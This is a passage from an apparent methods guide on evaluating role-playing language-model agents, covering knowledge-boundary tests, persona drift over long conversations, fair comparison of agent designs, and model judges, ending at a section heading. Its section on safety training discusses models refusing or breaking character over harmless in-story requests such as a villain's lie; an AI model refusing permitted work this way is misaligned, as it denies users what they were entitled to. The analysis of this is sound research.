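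The size of the effect is harder to trust. Option A is always the conscientious choice and option B is always the one that fits the role, so a model that tends to pick the first option would appear principled. The agent's instructions also state which option is which.

A more basic problem is that the value assigned to a role sometimes has little to do with the role. One persona is a community leader who connects her neighbours and reports local problems, but her assigned value is to put individual autonomy and personal gain above the community. She must decide whether to give in to an influential resident who threatens to withdraw support. The untrained version of Qwen2.5-7B chose community harmony, which counts as a failure to follow the role. Someone who read only her description would probably have made the same choice. Conflicts like this are difficult to write well, and at least one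 of four reviewers found the conflict less than significant in 31.8% of the groups. One team leader then settled those cases.

Lai and colleagues also report that care and family roles bring out more role-following than technical ones, but this holds for the two small models they discuss and not for GPT-4.1. Care roles had the highest ratio of the eight categories in Qwen2.5-7B and the lowest in GPT-4.1, which suggests that evaluators should not apply conclusions about role types from one model to another.

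### What a character could not know

The monk's mention of Christopher Nolan is a knowledge-boundary error, meaning that the answer used information the character could not have. The model may have failed to infer that a monk in 1125 cannot know about films, or it may have inferred this and answered anyway. RPEval scores the answer zero in either case.

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them using 40 real and fictional characters, eight each from English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Some questions are about modern things that a historical character could not know, such as smartphones. Others are about people from outside the character's world. Shakespeare, for example, gets questions about Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*.

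The agent answers two kinds of question about each limit, in separate sessions. The first is a yes-or-no question, such as whether Shakespeare knows Beth Harmon. Correctly answering no shows that the agent can identify the limit. The second is a multiple-choice question, such as who taught Beth Harmon to play chess. One of the five options is the true answer, a custodian called Mr Shaibel, but an agent playing Shakespeare should choose "I cannot answer that question". Choosing this option shows that the agent can stay within the limit.

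| Model | Noticed the limit | Obeyed the limit | Noticed it but answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |

Noticing a limit and obeying it are quite separate skills. Qwen3-8B was the worst at noticing limits but the second best at obeying them. GPT-5.5 noticed the limit and answered anyway only 4.5% of the time with modern objects, but 87.8% of the time with people from outside the character's world.

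Han and colleagues then checked whether the model had the information at all by asking for the same fact while it played Beth Harmon herself. In the cases where GPT-5.5 had denied knowing someone and then given the true answer, it also answered correctly as that person 98.3% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so 100% of the time. These models have the fact but fail to withhold it when playing a character who wouldn't know it. This explanation fits GPT-4o less well. On about 570 questions about people outside the character's world, it recognized that the character wouldn't know the person but answered anyway. It picked the true answer on only 60 of these questions and a wrong one on the rest.

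A follow-up experiment asked GPT-4o both questions in the same conversation, first whether the character knew the person and then the factual question. The model obeyed the limit 80.6% of the time, up from 10.4%. Han and colleagues caution that it may only have been staying consistent with the "no" it had just given. Still, a developer could try having an agent consider what the character knows before each reply. An evaluator should also decide which version of the test to use, because users don't usually ask whether a character knows someone before asking about that person.

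The material has some oddities. The instructions tell the agent both to select "the correct answer" and to choose what the character would say, which may push it towards the facts. The 732 factual questions about outside people rely on only 80 yes-or-no questions, so one mistaken "yes" affects about nine results. CHARM also places Rocky Balboa among its historical characters, which it defines as pre-1900, although his first film came out in 1976. The only acceptable response is a flat refusal. An agent playing Shakespeare well would be more likely to ask who Beth Harmon is, but a multiple-choice test cannot credit that response.

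### How the choice of format changes a ranking

Suppose a game studio wants an agent to play Mrs Pell, a London pawnbroker in 1845 who has never given a customer an extra day. It builds three agents on the same language model. The plain agent has only her persona. The trained agent has also been fine-tuned on hard-hearted decisions. Before each reply, the checking agent writes itself a private note about whether Mrs Pell could know the answer.

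The studio begins with a reference test. A customer asks Mrs Pell what she will lend on a coat, and the reference answer is "Two shillings, and I am robbing myself." The plain agent replies, "Two shillings, and I rob myself at that," which shares five of the reference's seven words. The checking agent's reply, "Two shillings for the coat, and be quick," shares three. The trained agent's reply, "One shilling. Take it or go," shares none and ranks last, although it is arguably the best portrayal of Mrs Pell of the three.

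The next test is a dilemma in which a widow begs for one more week to redeem her wedding ring. The trained agent sells the ring, and the other two give her the week. Finally, a customer asks what Mrs Pell does when her smartphone battery dies. The checking agent replies that it doesn't know what he means, while the other two recommend carrying a spare charger.

| Agent | Reference answer | Value conflict | Knowledge limit |
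|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1st | Joint 2nd | Joint 2nd |
| Trained | 3rd | 1st | Joint 2nd |
| Checking | 2nd | Joint 2nd | 1st |

Published results show the same kind of reversal as the invented example of Mrs Pell. When Lai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on role-consistent choices, the share of decisions on the role's side rose from 6–15%, depending on the type of role, to 80–89%. The same training lowered the ROUGE-L score on one part of RoleBench from 0.238 to 0.210. In the 2025 *CoSER* experiments, GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on InCharacter's individual traits (76.5% to 72.6%) but lower on LifeChoice (76.0% to 86.1%).

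The studio should therefore consider what players will do in the shop. The dilemma matters most if they come to haggle over rings, but the knowledge test should get more weight if they like to tease historical characters about smartphones, as some certainly will.

### How long to keep talking

Most of these tests are short. RPEval, RoleCDE and CHARM need one reply per question, PingPong conversations have four or five replies on average, and *CoSER* scenes have at most 20 turns. Choosing a test's length also means choosing whether to look for persona drift, the gradual loss of the persona during a conversation. By 2024, researchers had found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

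Long tests are expensive if every question needs its own long conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Persistent Personas?* by generating conversations of more than 100 rounds, cutting each one at ten points, and placing the resulting pieces before questions from existing tests. They could then use the same RoleBench questions and InCharacter interview to compare an agent's responses at the start, middle and end of a conversation.

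The experiments covered eight characters, including Gaston, HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. In half the conversations the user asked about the character's life, and in the other half the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. Knowledge, style and staying in character declined in both kinds of conversation, but more when the user wanted help. The decline was smaller in larger models. All the conversations fitted within the models' input limits, so the decline did not come from the software cutting off the persona.

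The characters became more like the model with no persona, rather than random. Early on, Gemini's Gaston favoured words such as "magnificent", while the model without a persona was more likely to introduce itself as an AI. Over the conversations, wording typical of the characters became rarer and wording typical of the models without personas became more common. Some scores improved as this happened. For example, the agents got better at refusing harmful requests because they were turning back into ordinary assistants. An evaluator who tracked only refusals would have missed the loss of the character.

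More than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, are shorter than this. But newer models' portrayals weaken well before round 100. In September 2026, Leins and colleagues reported on 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 of them the agent's. The agent played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, model judges who had not seen the persona rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 54. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

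Reminders helped, though none stopped the decline:

| What the agent received during the conversation | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| A two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The whole persona again, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Instructions about the particular behaviours that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 |

The study did not compare these scores with those of real students, who might also show fewer symptoms later in a conversation. Part of the fall could come from the conversation moving to other topics. The differences between the rows are more informative, since all the agents had the same kind of conversation.

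The baseline for measuring consistency matters too. *SPASM* (2026) puts the same questions to an agent before and during a conversation and measures how far its answers have moved. That suits a survey respondent whose goals should stay fixed for an hour, but it would wrongly penalize a character whose answers change because she has just learned that her brother is dead. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separately measures whether each line fits the persona, whether it fits the earlier lines, and whether the agent's answers to questions stay consistent. The comparison with earlier lines is useful for a character who is supposed to change, because those lines can include the one in which she heard the news.

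## Comparing different agent designs fairly

The game studio's three pawnbrokers all ran on the same language model, so any difference between their scores had to come from the rest of the design. Published comparisons often change several things at once. One team's agent may have a newer model, a longer persona, a larger memory and three model calls per reply, so nobody can tell which of these raised its score.

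### Crossing models with designs

The usual remedy is to run every design on every model. Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, compared ways of writing a persona like this. The simplest was a narrative summary of the character. The most elaborate, MRPrompt, sorts the character's life into recurring situations, each with its own feelings and habits, and adds instructions for picking the right one from the conversation. A model judge rated single replies from 1 to 10 on eight measures, which gave these averages for three of the models:

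| Model | Narrative summary | MRPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.95 | 8.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8.08 | 8.07 |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.11 | 8.13 |

Each row shows the effect of the design, and each column shows the effect of the model. The paper emphasizes a diagonal comparison, in which the small Qwen3-8B with MRPrompt (8.12) matches the much larger GLM-4.7 without it (8.11). This comparison changes both the design and the model, but the right-hand column supports a similar conclusion, because the three models score within 0.06 of one another when they all use MRPrompt. However, each score comes from a single run, and a second run might have changed any of them by that much.

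MRPrompt combines two changes, the sorted persona and the instructions. On Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 7.85 to 7.93 with the instructions alone, to 7.97 with the sorted persona alone, and to 8.07 with both. On GLM-4-9B-Chat, the sorted persona accounted for nearly all the gain.

### The same information in the same form

Wang and colleagues wrote all their personas from the same source material, but the personas may still contain different information. The sorted version has fields for when a habit applies and which phrases should trigger it, and a narrative summary may omit these details. Some of the gain could therefore come from extra facts about the character.

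A scene's layout can also affect results, even when the facts are identical. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether characters use facts they could not have heard or seen. Each of the 480 scenes has a twin in which only the hidden fact is different. The leak rate is how much more often a model mentions the scene's own hidden fact than the twin's, which it could only guess. In two open-weight models that otherwise kept characters within their knowledge, changing only the scene's layout or the character's description raised the leak rate from under 10 percentage points to over 60. Combined changes raised it from near zero to 13 points in one proprietary model and 21 in another.

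If one memory system presents scenes as a script and another presents them as paragraphs, an evaluator may end up comparing layouts. Zhang also found that the leak stopped when the model received only what the character observes. A design that filters the scene first would therefore score better, and the credit would belong to the design rather than the base model.

### Equal numbers of model calls

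The checking pawnbroker writes a private note before each reply, so it makes two model calls where the plain pawnbroker makes one. If it performs better, the note may be the reason, or any extra call might have helped as much. The studio could test this by letting the plain pawnbroker write two replies and choose one.

Whether a team of agents outperforms a single model can depend on how many answers the single model is allowed. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine studies that compared such teams with a single model. In 123 comparisons the team beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared once the single model could answer several times and combine the results. In one of the studies, which covered 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a five-agent debate averaged 0.715, higher than a single answer (0.670) but lower than a majority vote among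 the five agents' first answers, before any discussion (0.747).

Counting calls is not quite enough, because agents in a discussion also have to read one another's messages. Suppose K agents talk for T rounds, and from the second round on each reads the others' latest messages. The number of independent answers that would use the same number of tokens is

k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

where r is the reply's share of the tokens in a single answer, prompt included. Five agents talking for two rounds make ten calls. If the prompt and the reply are equally long, r is 0.5 and the discussion costs as much as 20 independent answers. In role-play the persona is often much longer than the reply. With a prompt of 1,900 tokens and a reply of 100, r is 0.05 and the figure is 11.

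There is no obvious way to take a majority vote among five in-character replies. For free-form text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a different baseline, in which the model writes several replies independently and one last call reads them all and writes the final one. This baseline should use the same total number of tokens as the more complicated design. When an exact match is impossible, a gain from the complicated design counts only if it beats a baseline that used at least as many tokens. If a baseline does equally well with fewer tokens, that is enough to reject the claimed gain.

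Two other papers from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* reports that single agents matched or beat teams when both had the same number of thinking tokens. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, a team with two to three times the computation of a single agent only tied with it. None of this work scored the portrayal of characters, so a separate planner might still improve role-play enough to justify the extra model calls. That design would have to be tested against a single agent given the same amount of computation.

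### One language at a time

A ranking in one language may not hold in another. In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, two models from 2024 ranked in opposite orders in English and Chinese on a measure of how well the reply fits the persona and the conversation. With the narrative persona, Llama 3.2 3B scored 7.39 in English and InternLM2.5 7B scored 6.96. In Chinese, Llama scored 6.18 and InternLM scored 7.31. InternLM has the higher average across both languages, which would mislead a studio whose players all write in English.

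The English and Chinese test items come from different novels, so Llama's drop from 7.39 to 6.18 may be partly due to characters that are harder to role-play. Comparing the two models within each language avoids this problem.

### Characters the model already knows

A model that has learned about Draco Malfoy from its training data can play him from a poor description, which doesn't help a studio whose character is newly invented. It also makes agent designs hard to compare, because the model can fill the gaps in a bad persona from memory.

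Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tried to remove this advantage by removing the name. Wherever the character's name appeared in the prompt, they put a marker meaning "anonymous character". The agent replied, and they restored the name before scoring so that the scorer would not react to the marker. They did this on 8,032 questions from CharacterEval and on part of RoleAgentBench, which has 54 characters in English and Chinese. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025. On CharacterEval's average for character consistency, which runs from 1 to 5, the results were:

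| Model | With the name | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |

Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. In the full results, GPT-4o's scores fell on all 12 measures, five of them significantly. Gemini's fell on 11 and Llama's on eight, none significantly. On RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o mini compared pairs of replies in both orders and chose the replies written with the name more often than those written without it.

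Peng and Chen conclude that anonymity degrades performance and that earlier results may have benefited from memorized characters. The results mostly point in that direction, but the effects on CharacterEval are small and give only weak support for a general claim. One of the three models clearly got worse, by about a tenth of a point on a scale four points wide, and the models' ranking did not change.

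It is also unclear what GPT-4o lost when the character's name was removed. Half of the drop in its average comes from one of the five measures, persona behaviour, which fell from 2.839 to 2.607. Its three knowledge measures fell by about 0.05 each, and none of those drops was significant. If the name had mainly been helping the model recall facts about the character, the knowledge measures should have fallen most. A published set of sample replies suggests that GPT-4o may instead have written plainer dialogue for a character called "anonymous". The named Malfoy begins by scoffing, in brackets, while the anonymous one speaks without any gesture.

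A second experiment fits this explanation. Peng and Chen told the anonymous agents their character's Myers-Briggs personality type, such as INTJ. In one version, the model worked out the type by answering a 60-item questionnaire in character, so the type added no outside information. GPT-4o's character consistency still rose from 2.801 to 2.975 on the 43 characters in this test, and its score for diversity of expression rose from 2.020 to 2.938. Gemini's consistency rose by only 0.028, and Llama's fell by 0.011. In the sample replies, the Malfoy agent that was given a personality type scoffs again and crosses his arms.

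The small effects don't show that the models played their roles without using what they remembered about the characters, because the prompts removed only the target's name. The prompt for an anonymous Harry Potter could still mention his friends Ron and Hermione, which would be enough for most readers to identify him. Peng and Chen acknowledge this problem. Llama may have scored the same without the name because it recognized the characters anyway.

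Wang and colleagues masked more, giving characters aliases in both the persona and the dialogue and removing other references that would give away the book. They then scored how closely each reply matched the one the same model had written with the real names. With narrative personas, seven small models scored between 7.4 and 8.7 out of 10 in English. The models may have relied on the description or recognized the characters despite the aliases, and the score cannot distinguish between the two.

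Newer models are still sensitive to characters' names, at least when reading dialogue. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) used 508 multiple-choice questions about dialogue and replaced the names with ordinary pseudonyms, leaving ranks and relationships intact. Scores fell by an average of 3.54 to 9.74 points for a base model not trained for the task and three larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B. A model trained for the task showed no overall drop. These questions test comprehension, so they don't show how well the models would play the same characters.

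Another approach is to use characters that no model can have read about. In *FURINA* (2025), every model did better on established characters than on invented ones, by between 0.04 points (Qwen3-8B in English) and 19.02 points (DeepSeek-R1). The gaps were larger in reasoning models. But invented characters may also have thinner descriptions or less distinctive voices. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) partly addresses this problem by describing known and unknown characters under the same headings.

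The two approaches would work better together. An evaluator could give ordinary names to both famous and invented characters. Renaming an invented character such as Mrs Pell should not lower performance, since no model was trained on text about her. If it does, renaming has an effect unrelated to the model's prior knowledge of the character, and the evaluator can subtract that drop from the drop for famous characters.

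### Two kinds of memory

*From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of giving an agent a long memory. Most memory systems have a language model read old conversations and write down neutral facts. The paper's own system, DualMem, also writes down what the facts mean to the character. In one example, the facts are that a Ms Zhang missed choir while being treated for tuberculosis and that her neighbours have been avoiding her. DualMem adds the insight that she is staying away from people because she fears stigma. An agent playing her counsellor can then bring up the neighbours, while one with only the facts asks about her symptoms.

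The test had 2,156 questions for 138 personas. Every system used the same software to search its memory, retrieved the ten most relevant entries, and passed them to the same role-playing agent. GPT-5.1 scored all the replies from 1 to 5. With the search software, agent and judge held constant, a better score must come from what was in the memory.

They do not show why the memory was better. DualMem's memories came from a model with 4 billion parameters that had been trained for the job on similar material. Most of the rival systems used DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion parameters and no such training. DualMem averaged 4.16 and the best rival 4.01. (The 4.01 may be a slip, as that system's four component scores average 3.97. The next best had 4.00.) Removing parts of DualMem, and adding insights to two of the rivals, gives a fuller picture:

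| Model that writes the memory | Facts only | Facts and insights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 4B | 4.01 | 4.16 |
| Untrained 4B | not reported | 4.02 |
| Untrained 685B, O-Mem system | 3.98 | 4.07 |
| Untrained 685B, PreMem system | 3.99 | 4.04 |

Removing either the training or the insights eliminates nearly all of DualMem's lead. The bottom two rows are the cleanest test of the central idea because only the insights are new, while the system and the writing model stay the same. The gains there were 0.09 and 0.05. Measuring how much the rest of the DualMem design contributes would require training the rival systems on the same data or running DualMem with DeepSeek-V3.2.

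Two more differences favour DualMem. When it retrieves an insight, it also fetches the facts linked to it, so ten entries may give the agent more text than ten entries from a rival system. DualMem was also trained on rewards from GPT-5.1, the same model that judged it in the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues checked the scores against a second model judge and two people, which reduces this second concern.

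The choice of test also matters. One test has questions designed so that a good answer needs an insight. LoCoMo tests plain factual recall, and on it DualMem scored 34.0, while O-Mem scored 38.9 and PreMem 37.9. The difference in size between the writing models may explain this, but a developer whose agent mostly has to remember facts such as birthdays should look at LoCoMo first.

### When safety training changes the part

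The base model also brings its developer's safety training to every role. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked whether this spoils villains. They took scenes from the CoSER collection and had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four moral levels. The test set has 800 characters, 200 from each level. The prompt told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and the scene. A model judge rated flaws by severity, as in CoSER's own test, but the formula adds a penalty for the worst one:

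5 − 0.5 × (sum of the severities) − 0.1 × (worst severity) + 0.15 × (number of turns)

A character with four turns and two flaws, of severity 2 and 3, would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6, or 2.8. The averages over all models were:

| Moral level | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | – | 3.14 |
| Egoists | – | 2.71 |
| Villains | Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

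Scores drop most between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, so selfishness seems to cause more trouble than outright malice. GLM-4.6 played villains best, scoring 2.96. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.48 and came 16th of 18 entries, although it was near the top of a leaderboard for general chat.

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. This is plausible and fits the earlier findings that models play characters too cautiously, but the experiment compares finished models from different companies, which also differ in size, training data and much else. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored even lower on villains than Claude Opus 4.1 did, and the paper does not identify them as unusually safe. Villains may also be harder to play for other reasons, since a manipulator has to say one thing and want another. The penalties for individual traits don't fit the theory neatly either. Loyal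 moral paragons had an average penalty of 3.43, higher than the 3.33 for cruel villains.

A better test would compare the same model before and after safety training. Training in the opposite direction gives a hint of what it might find. When Lai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to side with its roles, its choices changed dramatically while its score on a set of school mathematics problems stayed at about 90%. The model had been able to make the role's choice all along. (Its score on a test of truthfulness fell by three points, so the change may not have been entirely free.)

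Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on what the model declined to do. Suppose a player asks a character who is a poisoner to lie to the inspector about where she was. The lie harms nobody outside the story, so a model that breaks character to explain that honesty is important has failed. If the player asks for a working recipe for poison, the developer probably wants the model to withhold it. The model can do this in character, since a careful poisoner would also keep the recipe from a stranger. An evaluator who scores both refusals as zero would penalize the model for doing what its developer intended in the second case.

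Many poor portrayals of villains involve no refusal. In one scene from *Too Good to be Bad*, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1, in thinking mode, had them trade insults and threats until the scene became a shouting match. The characters were nasty enough, but they had stopped scheming. It would be odd to call this excessive caution, although Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may discourage deceit more than plain aggression.

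Refusals therefore need their own column in the results, as in Gusev's PingPong. If the evaluator leaves them out of the average, a model that refuses the 30 nastiest of 100 scenes is scored only on the 70 easiest. The evaluator can avoid this by also comparing the models on the scenes that all of them played.

### How many characters are in the sample

A test with 1,000 items sounds large, but if they come from 50 characters, it contains much less evidence than 1,000 unrelated items would. An agent that misunderstands Mrs Pell will probably get several of her questions wrong for the same reason. Statisticians describe this with a within-character correlation. It is 0 if two items about the same character are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all the items about a character give the same result. With m items per character and a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

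number of items ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If a test has 50 characters with 20 items each, and results on items for the same character have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 345. If the agent gets 70% of the items right, the 95% margin of error is about 4.8 percentage points. Ignoring the clustering would give a margin of 2.8 points, and an evaluator might then report a difference that was only noise.

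Writing more questions about the same characters helps little. With 100 items for each of the 50 characters, the test grows to 5,000 items, but the effective sample size rises only to 459 and cannot exceed 500 however many items are added for those characters. Spreading the original 1,000 items over 200 characters would raise the effective sample size to 714.

If the correlation were also 0.1 in the studies above, the same arithmetic would make CharacterEval's 8,032 questions about 77 characters equivalent to about 709 independent ones, and the 2,156 memory questions about 138 personas equivalent to about 876. The true correlations could be higher or lower. When two designs answer the same questions, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores. Those differences may well cluster by character. Removing a name, for example, should matter more for Harry Potter than for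 a minor character the model had learned little about.

### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to judge a comparison between designs:

- The exact version and settings of every base model, with each design run on the same models.
- The full persona text and the layout of the prompt, along with what each memory system passed to the agent and how long it was.
- The resources each design used. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. The score of a simpler design with at least the same budget belongs beside them.
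- Which parts had special training, on what data, and whether the judge also supplied the training reward.
- Separate results for each language.
- Separate results for famous characters, the same characters renamed, and invented ones, with a note of which names and clues remained.
- The refusal rate, and scores on the items that every model answered.
- The number of characters and scenes as well as items, the number of runs, and a margin of error that allows for clustering.

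## Scoring role-play with a language model as judge

Model judges produced many of the scores in the last two sections, including the flaw counts for CoSER's scenes and the ratings of DualMem's replies. Since 2025, some studies have reported that these judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with one another, while others have reported that the judges miss mistakes most readers would catch.

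### Setting up a judge

The game studio could use a judge to evaluate Mrs Pell, its pawnbroker, in two ways. With a rubric, the judge scores one reply at a time. The rubric in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) runs from 1, for a reply that clearly doesn't fit the profile, to 5, for one that clearly does. With a pairwise prompt, the judge reads two replies to the same customer and picks the better one. A rubric needs fewer judgements when there are many agents, since ten agents need ten scores per customer but 45 pairwise comparisons. However, a scale of five whole numbers produces a lot of ties.

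Pairwise judges sometimes favour whichever reply comes first. Evaluators usually correct for this by asking twice and swapping the order of the replies the second time. If the judge picks the reply shown first both times, the evaluator records a tie, because the judge's choice depended on the order.

The judge also needs at least the persona and the conversation so far to compare a reply against. It may also be given a reference answer, the original scene from a book or examples of how the character usually behaves. Many evaluators add a second judge from another company, partly because a model may give higher scores to text from its own model family. Two judges can still make the same mistake, so agreement between them does not replace a comparison with human ratings.

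For that check, people rate a sample of the same replies without seeing the judge's scores. People's ratings are imperfect too, but a judge that replaces them should at least match them. The sample should include hard negatives, wrong answers written to look plausible. Suppose the widow begs Mrs Pell for another week to redeem her ring. "As an AI, I cannot lend money" is an easy negative, and almost any judge will reject it. "Another week, then, my dear, and mind the step" is a hard one. A judge that mostly rewards good period dialogue will give it full marks because it sounds like a London shop in 1845, even though Mrs Pell has never given a customer an extra day.

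### Recognizing who is speaking

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, tested whether models can work out who is speaking, which they consider a prerequisite for judging how well someone plays a part. Each item has two turns of dialogue. The model learns who spoke first and divides its confidence among four candidates for the second speaker, each with a written profile. The wrong candidates have profiles similar to the right one. Most of the dialogue, 26,208 items, comes from English novels. Another 1,658 items come from Chinese screenplays, and 699 come from videos in which experts explain a subject to people at five levels, from child to expert. (These last items have five candidates.)

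In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and Ron's reply ends, "You're getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy, Harry." The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 75% confidence to Hermione as the speaker and 10% to Ron, because the tone seemed too measured for him.

An earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy of the models tested, at 68.8%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.0% and GPT-4o 40.9%. Twenty human volunteers averaged 90.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet "human enough" to judge role-play.

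The gap of 22 points is hard to interpret because the models and the people took different tests. To build the models' test, Zhou and colleagues dropped very short replies and every item where another model, Qwen-max, assigned the right answer a confidence above 50%. This cut more than 110,000 items to 28,565. The 68.8% is Gemini's accuracy on the items that remained, and Gemini would probably score higher on ordinary dialogue. Qwen-max's score of 36.1% is low partly because the filter removed items it was likely to get right.

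The volunteers answered 50 questions that DeepSeek-R1 had all gotten confidently wrong. DeepSeek-R1 would score zero on them, and Gemini's score could be well above or below 68.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this choice of questions conservative because people did well where a strong model had failed. That would be right if the same questions were hard for both, but a model's confident mistakes can include questions that are easy for people, like the one about Ron. The human result does show that a strong model can be confidently wrong about things most readers see at once.

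It also comes almost entirely from novels, which supplied 45 of the 50 questions. People got 93% of those right. On the three questions from Chinese screenplays they got 60%, about the same as Gemini's 60.3% on the full set of screenplay items, although three questions are far too few for a comparison. Some items are also faulty. One lists both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as candidates. Another marks Tywin Lannister as the right answer, but the explanation printed with it supports his son Tyrion.

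Even a perfect version of this test would measure a skill that judges rarely need. The studio's judge doesn't have to guess who is behind the counter, because the prompt names Mrs Pell. Identifying a speaker is at most a precondition for judging quality. A judge could confuse Ron with Hermione on one line and still notice when Ron sounds too formal. It could also identify Ron because the reply mentions "Harry", which is unrelated to how well Ron is played.

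The comparisons between models are more useful for choosing a judge. QwQ-32B, which had extensive training in reasoning, scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B. Two Doubao models did worse after being fine-tuned for role-play, so an agent that plays characters well may not judge them well. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

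### Spotting a near miss

Li and colleagues tested newer judges in August 2026, on a task closer to what judges do in practice. They used replies written to express a high or low level of one Big Five personality trait, such as agreeableness. In each easy group, the judge scores the same reply twice, once with the right profile and once with the opposite one. The reply should score higher with the right profile. Each hard group has the right pairing of profile and reply, plus two near misses. One near miss replaces the reply with one written for a different trait, and the other replaces the profile with one for a different trait.

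GPT-5.4 put the right pairing first in 97.0% of easy groups but only 44.6% of hard ones. Telling it to think about the speaker's aims, attitude and style before scoring raised its accuracy on hard groups to 46.6%. Three graduate students, who rated 50 groups of each kind with the same rubric, reached 98% on easy groups and 75% on hard ones.

The students' 75% suggests that some of the hard groups have no clear answer, and one published example supports this. In it, a friend congratulates a writer on finishing a book. The reply for a highly agreeable writer thanks the friend for being selfless and kind. One of the near misses, written for a highly extraverted writer, thanks the friend for helping and offers to take them out for dinner and drinks. An agreeable person could easily say that too. Agreeableness and extraversion are separate traits, so one reply can show both, and a judge that gives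 each reply a 5 has not made an obvious mistake.

### Ties and wrong orderings

Giving two replies the same score is a different failure from preferring the wrong one, and the published results make it possible to separate them. Li and colleagues report two measures. Pair-AUC gives a judge 1 point for each pair in the right order, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong order. Group accuracy counts only groups in which the right pairing scores strictly higher than every alternative, so a tie is a failure. An easy group contains just one pair, which means that the two measures differ only by the half points for ties:

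ties = 2 × (pair-AUC − group accuracy)

wrong order = 100% − group accuracy − ties

DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, had a pair-AUC of 88.55% and a group accuracy of 81.0%. It therefore tied 15.1% of the pairs and put 3.9% in the wrong order. The same calculation for the other judges gives:

| Judge, with the five-point rubric | Easy: right | Easy: tied | Easy: wrong | Hard: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
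| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0% | 15.1% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 77.8% | 16.1% | 6.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55.2% | 31.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| Mistral | 50.6% | 27.1% | 22.3% | 20.0% |

Most of the shortfall comes from ties, which account for all of GPT-5.4's failures on the easy groups and about four fifths of DeepSeek's. Only Mistral makes nearly as many outright mistakes as ties.

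The hard groups contain two pairs each, so the same subtraction no longer works, but the scores still give a minimum for the share of groups with a tie. GPT-5.4's pair-AUC on the hard groups was 78.9%. It failed 55.4% of them, so its average score per pair in those groups was (78.9 − 44.6) ÷ 55.4, or 0.62. A failed group averages 0.75 if it has one win and one tie, and at most 0.5 otherwise. For the average to reach 0.62, at least 48% of the failed groups must have had one win and one tie. So in at least a quarter of all the hard groups, GPT-5.4 rejected one near miss and gave the other the same score as the right pairing.

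This matters to the studio because the two failures have different remedies. A finer scale or a pairwise question can break ties, while a judge that prefers the wrong reply needs better instructions or has to be replaced. But changing the scale can also affect accuracy. Li and colleagues found that the judges' accuracy shifted noticeably when the rubric went from five points to seven.

### A score without whole numbers

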